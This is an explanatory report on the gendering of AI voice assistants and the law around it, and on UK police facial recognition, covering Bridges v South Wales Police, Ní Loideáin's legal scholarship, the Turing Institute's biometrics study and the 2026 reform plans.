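People bring gender stereotypes to their interactions with machines. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma online. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers labelled each partner as a human or an AI, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. They also asked participants to predict their partner's move. Participants who defected while expecting their partner to cooperate were exploiting that partner.

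Participants cooperated with female-labelled AI 55% of the time and with male-labelled AI 40% of the time. But when they defected against a female-labelled AI, exploitation was more often the motive than with any other kind of partner. The size of this effect depends on how exploitation is counted. With human and AI partners combined, Bazazi and colleagues' figures imply that participants exploited female-labelled partners in about 20% of all choices, non-binary ones in 22% and male ones in 11%. The rate was lower for male partners mainly because participants did not trust them to cooperate.

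Two newer experiments also found stereotyping. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) played a diverse group of listeners AI voices from a popular commercial platform, reading sexualised or neutral scripts. Listeners more often chose sexualised and submissive words for the female-sounding voices, and associated the male-sounding ones with dominance and positive traits. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), participants judged human and AI managers who had decided on awards. After an unfavourable decision, they penalised female-labelled managers disproportionately, and penalised female-labelled AI managers the most.

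These results support the claim that people apply ideas about women to machines. Ní Loideáin and Adams's argument also depends on the reverse, that using the machine changes how people see women. In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) reviewed the research and found little evidence that people who abuse assistants go on to treat other people the same way. They cited a study of an early chatbot whose users were far more aggressive than people are with each other. According to the researchers, these users knew that their words were harmless. Lima and Morisseau were more concerned that other people who hear the insults may take them as referring to real women, which supports Ní Loideáin and Adams's point about others in the room.

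Few researchers seem to have tested the reverse effect directly. Garza, Henley and Long's student poster, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant Helpfulness*, measured the attitudes of 62 people before and after they heard a recording of Siri with a male or female voice, and reported no significant change. This is weak evidence because the test was small and brief, and one result reported as non-significant would normally count as significant in a sample of that size. Madeleine Steeds of University College Dublin has also studied the question. *The Human-Computer Interaction@UCD Seminar*, ADAPT's announcement of her talk, noted that there was little data.

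There is better evidence that what an AI system says can change people's views. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports experiments in which AI content that reinforced gender stereotypes increased participants' existing bias, and content that challenged the stereotypes reversed it. The researchers varied the content, not the persona. If the finding carries over to voice assistants, a company would do more good by rewriting the assistant's replies than by changing its voice.

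### The Nadia paper

In 2021 Ní Loideáin, Adams and the legal scholar Damian Clifford wrote about Nadia, an assistant whose persona was much harder to separate from its use of data. Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency developed Nadia, a female character on a screen voiced by the actor Cate Blanchett, to answer questions about the scheme that pays for disabled people's support. The agency shelved the project before it reached the public.

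The authors were concerned that Nadia combined a female persona with technology meant to produce an emotional response, and that it used machine learning to monitor very sensitive health and biometric data. They were also concerned because its intended users were a group that international law treats as vulnerable to further human rights violations. They considered the rights to privacy and data protection most at risk, and also discussed dignity. They judged Nadia by EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither binds Australia, so the authors used them as standards for comparison, not as grounds for a legal claim.

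The case for applying data protection law is stronger for Nadia than for Siri. A sympathetic face might lead people to reveal more about their health than they would on a form, and the system would then process what they revealed. An impact assessment for Nadia would have to consider the persona even on a narrow reading of the GDPR. Because Nadia never launched, the paper is about safeguards the agency could have put in place, not harm to users. The paper was presented at the 2021 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, and the University of London lists it as a conference paper.

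### New defaults and the EU AI Act

Publicity changed voice assistants before any of the three legal routes did. In 2017 journalists reported how submissively the assistants answered sexual insults, and in 2019 UNESCO used Siri's reply "I'd blush if I could" as the title of a report. Companies then made the replies more assertive. Siri had a female voice by default in 17 of its 21 languages until 2021. In March of that year, Apple announced that users would choose a voice at set-up, as UNESCO had recommended.

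By April 2021 all three of the main assistants were also denying that they had a gender. Siri compared itself to cacti and certain species of fish. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) compared these claims with how users referred to the assistants in 39,123 reviews and forum posts. "She" and "her" made up 81% of the pronouns for Siri and between 70% and 77% of those for Alexa. Google Assistant, which has no human name, was the only one that people mostly called "it", although its default voice was also female. The names may therefore matter more than their etymologies suggest, because people recognise them as women's names. The posts predate Apple's new set-up screen, so they do not show whether it affected the pronouns people used.

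A gender-neutral voice also has drawbacks. In five studies with 3,684 adults, reported in *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024), people rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was neither clearly male nor clearly female. The researchers thought this was mostly because such voices were unfamiliar, and that more exposure could overcome the effect.

Today's assistants generate most of their answers and often offer several voices, so critics can no longer judge an assistant from a short list of scripted replies. Some companion chatbots have much more openly sexual personas than Siri did. Hook and Sassine describe one in *He, her, they robot*: Ani, an anime-style character that came with the Grok chatbot in 2025. Its design encouraged users to build up affection to unlock a sexually explicit mode.

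The EU's AI Act requires an assessment that seems closer to what Ní Loideáin and Adams wanted. Under Article 27, certain organisations must assess a high-risk AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also report the results to a regulator, which the GDPR does not generally require.

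But the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system and covers only high-risk uses. Most voice assistants will not count as high-risk, as the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa points out in Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*. She wants legislators to classify gendered harm as high-risk and to require gender-based impact assessments. A public agency in the EU that wanted to use an assistant like Nadia would probably have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, because the Act classes most systems that infer emotions from biometric data as high-risk. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it and most other rules for such systems until December 2027 at the latest.

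## Police facial recognition and biometrics: research and government advice

The law Ní Loideáin relies on applies much more directly to police facial recognition than to voice assistants. In her work on Siri and Alexa, she had to stretch data protection law to cover a harm that came mostly from the assistants' names, voices and scripts. When police scan the faces in a crowd, the possible harm comes from collecting and analysing personal data, which Article 8 ECHR and data protection law already cover.

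### From camera to officer

In a live facial recognition deployment, police put cameras on a van or a pole in a busy place and load the system with a watchlist, a set of photographs chosen for that operation and taken mostly from custody records. The software converts each face in the live video into measurements, compares these with the faces on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts an operator, who compares the two pictures and decides whether nearby officers should approach the person. Police can lower the threshold to miss fewer wanted people, but this produces more false alerts.

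### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police led the British trials of facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal noted that the force's system could scan 50 faces a second and may have scanned about 500,000 in 2017 and 2018. Almost all belonged to people of no interest to the police, and the system deleted their biometric data immediately.

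Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him twice, first in a shopping street in December 2017 and then at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. In December, the force was looking for more than 900 people. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. In March, the only match was a woman convicted over a bomb hoax at the previous year's event, and officers took no action. The force could not check whether it had scanned Bridges but accepted his account. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he challenged both deployments and the force's continuing use of the system.

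He lost in the High Court in September 2019. The judges agreed that scanning a face interferes with private life, even if the system keeps the data only for a moment. But they found the interference lawful and proportionate. They held that the police already had a common law power, developed by judges rather than set out in a statute, to collect information for policing. They also found that the Data Protection Act 2018, a government code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies provided enough rules for using the system.

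In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed three of his five grounds of appeal. The most important was that the interference was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 ECHR requires. The judges found that the force's policies left too much to individual officers on two points, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". Officers could put people on a watchlist merely because they were of possible interest for intelligence, and the policies set no real limits on where the cameras could go.

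The second successful ground followed from the first. The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the basis that its deployments complied with Article 8, so it had not dealt with the risks created by those two gaps.

The third concerned the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. South Wales Police had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not release full details of the faces used to train it. One officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were wrong, compared with 66% of those for men. The judges pointed out that he didn't know the sex or race of everyone who had walked past without setting off an alert. They ruled that the force should have tried to find out whether the software was biased,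 but did not find that it was.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and said that an impact with very little weight "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". They also rejected his complaint about a separate data protection policy document. Their only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which did not ban the technology.

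The ruling on proportionality is in tension with Ní Loideáin's work on data retention, where one of her main objections was the number of innocent people affected. This was also one of the Court of Justice's main objections when it annulled the Data Retention Directive. The Court of Appeal left some room for that argument. It noted that Bridges had challenged specific deployments, and said that a challenge to a general policy or a statute might require judges to weigh the effect on everyone.

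### Her 2024 chapter on lawfulness

*Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2024), a chapter by Ní Loideáin, examines whether the police had a proper legal basis and leaves proportionality aside. She welcomed the Court of Appeal's result but thought the courts, including the European Court of Human Rights, had become too relaxed about the legal basis part of the Article 8 test.

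She starts from what she calls the traditional approach. In cases on secret surveillance, the Strasbourg Court required national law to set out six things:

- the offences that can justify the surveillance
- the categories of people it can cover
- how long it can last
- how officials examine, use and store the data
- what precautions apply when they share it
- when they must erase it

If a state failed at this stage, the judges did not go on to consider proportionality. This benefited citizens because governments knew in advance what a surveillance law had to contain.

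Ní Loideáin argues that the Strasbourg Court has moved to an "à la carte" approach, requiring fewer safeguards for measures it considers less intrusive and sometimes merging lawfulness with proportionality. Her main example is *Catt v United Kingdom*. Catt, an elderly campaigner, won because keeping his data on a police database was disproportionate. The judges noted "significant ambiguity" in the criteria for collecting the data, but declined to decide whether the common law was an adequate basis for collecting it. Two of them objected in a separate opinion that this was the central issue in the case.

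This omission mattered in *Bridges*. The UK Supreme Court had accepted the common law basis in Catt's case in 2015, and Strasbourg had left that point undecided, so the High Court could rely heavily on the Supreme Court's reasoning a few months after the Strasbourg judgment. Ní Loideáin criticises the High Court for doing so and for never testing the police rules against the six safeguards. The High Court had distinguished facial recognition from DNA, which reveals much more about a person, and from covert interception.

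She sees the Court of Appeal's "who" and "where" questions as two of the six safeguards. The "who" question closely matches the safeguard on categories of people, but the "where" question is harder to match because the list does not mention places. The list also comes from cases about secret surveillance, while South Wales Police had put up signs and announced its deployments on social media. Bridges's own barrister accepted that the law needs to be more precise when a measure is more intrusive, which is close to the sliding scale that Ní Loideáin criticises. Her argument is stronger as a case for better law than as a description of what Article 8 already requires for cameras used openly.

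Her comparison of live and retrospective searches is more persuasive. Police can also run facial recognition on stored images, such as old CCTV footage, and both European courts have treated real-time surveillance as more invasive than searching stored data. Ní Loideáin argues that the courts have not explained why tracking someone's movements or attendance at protests over months or years should be less invasive than identifying them once. She made the same point about phone records, where the intrusion comes from what the records reveal when combined.

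The Strasbourg Court first ruled on live facial recognition in July 2023, after she wrote the chapter. The case, *Glukhin v Russia*, concerned a man whom Moscow police had identified and arrested after a peaceful solo protest on the metro. The judges found a breach of Article 8 and said that the use of facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards. But they expressed only "strong doubts" about the quality of Russian law and decided the case on necessity, much as in *Catt*. They also said that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, so the ranking she questions remains in place.

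### Existing powers or a new law

South Wales Police and the Home Secretary argued in *Bridges* that the common law gave officers enough authority to use facial recognition. A practical argument for this view is that no statute can anticipate every operation. The High Court said it was neither necessary nor practical for legislation to specify exactly which offences justify a place on a watchlist or how sensitive the software should be. Policies are also quicker to change than legislation when the technology improves.

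The Court of Appeal did not reject this position entirely. By then both sides agreed that the police had the power to use the system, and the judges discussed correcting the defects through clearer policies but did not say that Parliament had to act. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers in England and Wales, later issued national guidance.

Ní Loideáin responds that the guidance is not binding and is still too broad. It allows watchlists to include possible victims, and South Wales Police's impact assessment also lists witnesses. The guidance advises forces to get expert legal advice on their use of the technology, which she reads as an admission that following the guidance does not guarantee lawfulness. She does not think the courts can fill the gap either, because judges decide only the issues in the cases that people bring. The Police and Criminal Evidence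 Act 1984 and its code already specify when police may take DNA and fingerprints, so Parliament has regulated biometric data in detail before.

For the same reason, she supports legislation written for facial recognition instead of adding new ethical standards to existing law. She does not call for a ban on its use in public spaces, which more than 80,000 people supported by signing Liberty's petition. Her most specific proposal is that police should have to publish the threshold they use and explain any departure from the manufacturer's default. She cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, in which Black people began to receive significantly more false matches than white or Asian people at lower thresholds. The chapter has less detail on the "who question". She wants legislation to limit watchlists but does not say which offences should qualify.

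### The Alan Turing Institute study

Ní Loideáin studied a wider range of technologies with Stockwell, Hughes and Carolyn Ashurst of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. For *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2024), they reviewed the literature and interviewed 35 people from universities, campaign groups, government, policing and industry. They also held a workshop with 12 officials, sent freedom of information requests to the Home Office and surveyed 662 UK adults.

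They distinguished systems that identify people from "inferential" systems, which are claimed to detect emotions, attention or lies. Respondents were much more comfortable with identification systems.

| Use of biometrics | Comfortable | Wanted specific regulation | Wanted a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking identity at the UK border | 85% | 84% | 2% |
| Identifying suspects in crowds | 60–61% | 81% | 5% |
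| Police judging whether someone is lying | 29% | 47% | 34% |
| Tracking students' or employees' engagement | 10% | 17% | 60% |
| Assessing job interview performance | 8% | 16% | 63% |

The crowd figures support both sides of the debate over *Bridges*. Most people accepted the police use that Bridges had challenged, but four in five wanted specific legal rules for it. More people trusted the police (79%) than retailers (38%) to use biometric systems responsibly, and 57% were uncomfortable with the police and companies sharing biometric data. Overall, 53% expected the benefits to outweigh the concerns and 24% expected the opposite.

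Stockwell and colleagues concluded that the public did not support police use of inferential systems such as polygraphs and emotion recognition. The survey supports this for lie detection, but its questions closest to emotion recognition were about job interviews, schools and workplaces, so the conclusion about police use is partly an inference.

A larger problem is that the nationally representative sample was 87% white and included only 18 Black respondents. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the views of the group most likely to be falsely matched at low thresholds. The researchers acknowledged that it might miss minority concerns and recommended a large separate survey of minority groups.

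The study made 17 recommendations, including a new legal category called "biometrics-based data". UK law treats data as biometric only when it serves to identify someone uniquely, so a system that estimates a stranger's mood or ethnicity can fall outside the definition. Some interviewees opposed a wider definition because it might give unreliable products the same standing as fingerprint matching. To address this, the study also recommended that the National Physical Laboratory independently test systems whose scientific basis was disputed, and that police be barred from using any that were not shown to work.

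Other recommendations included a public register of police biometric systems, guidance on searching stored images, and common standards for police and companies that use biometrics for public safety. The people consulted disagreed about whether Parliament needed to pass a new Act. The authors recommended updating existing legislation and adding codes of practice, a more cautious position than the one Ní Loideáin took in her own chapter, where she called for a law tailored to facial recognition.

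### The Home Office ethics committee

Ní Loideáin has also been a member since 2019 of the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group (BFEG), one of the bodies that supply the ethical standards she considers insufficient on their own. The group's notice *Three existing BFEG committee members are reappointed* (2023) announced her second three-year term, and she was reappointed again in 2026. In September 2025, ministers announced the group's new name, the Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee. The chair had proposed the change because the members' work increasingly covered AI and data ethics, according to the committee's *Home Office ethics committee renamed to reflect broader focus*.

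The committee advises Home Office ministers but cannot make them follow its advice, stop a police deployment or fine a force. It has some independence. ID Tech's *UK's Biometrics Ethics Group Gets Six New Members* reported that members start about 30% of the work themselves and can publish their findings without the department's approval. But the Home Office sponsors the committee, and members are unpaid and appointed on behalf of the Home Secretary, according to the Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences' *Science & Technology Ethics Advisory Committee (STEAC) Member Vacancies*.

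The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group is free to publish, but it has not always reported regularly. One annual report covered the period up to June 2022, and the next, for 2022 to 2024, was not released until 2025 (Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, 2025).

In 2021, during her first term, the group published a briefing note on police and private companies working together on live facial recognition, for example when a shopping centre's owner provides the cameras and the police provide the watchlist. The note recommended independent oversight of these arrangements. It was collective advice, and her individual part in it is not public. She cites the note in her chapter. The Turing study later raised similar concerns about private companies.

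### The law in late 2026

The government has now accepted that police need more specific legislation. In December 2025 it still maintained that a legal framework existed, but the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked for views on a new one. Ní Loideáin wants legislation mainly to limit police discretion, whereas the minister told Parliament that the government wanted to support the technology's "adoption with a clearer legal framework", according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025).

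The consultation closed in February 2026. The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks but did not respond until 4 November. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. It plans to make these changes through the Police Reform Bill, which would apply to law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses (EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026)). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supported the plan but wanted more detail on oversight. Until Parliament passes new rules, police rely on the common law, general data protection law and non-binding guidance.

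The decision to legislate matches the main argument of Ní Loideáin's chapter, though many others had argued for the same thing. A House of Lords committee and an independent review by the barrister Matthew Ryder had both called for legislation in 2022. The watchdog partly meets the Turing study's recommendation for independent scrutiny, but the study specifically called for compulsory testing before police use a system. The consultation also asked whether the framework should cover inferential tools, one of the study's main concerns. The separate code for businesses is further from the study's recommendations, which included the same standards for police and companies doing public safety work.

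The day after the announcement, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office might also use live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. That would add a new group of people to watchlists and put cameras in more places. The Court of Appeal said police could not leave decisions about who goes on watchlists and where cameras are used to individual officers.
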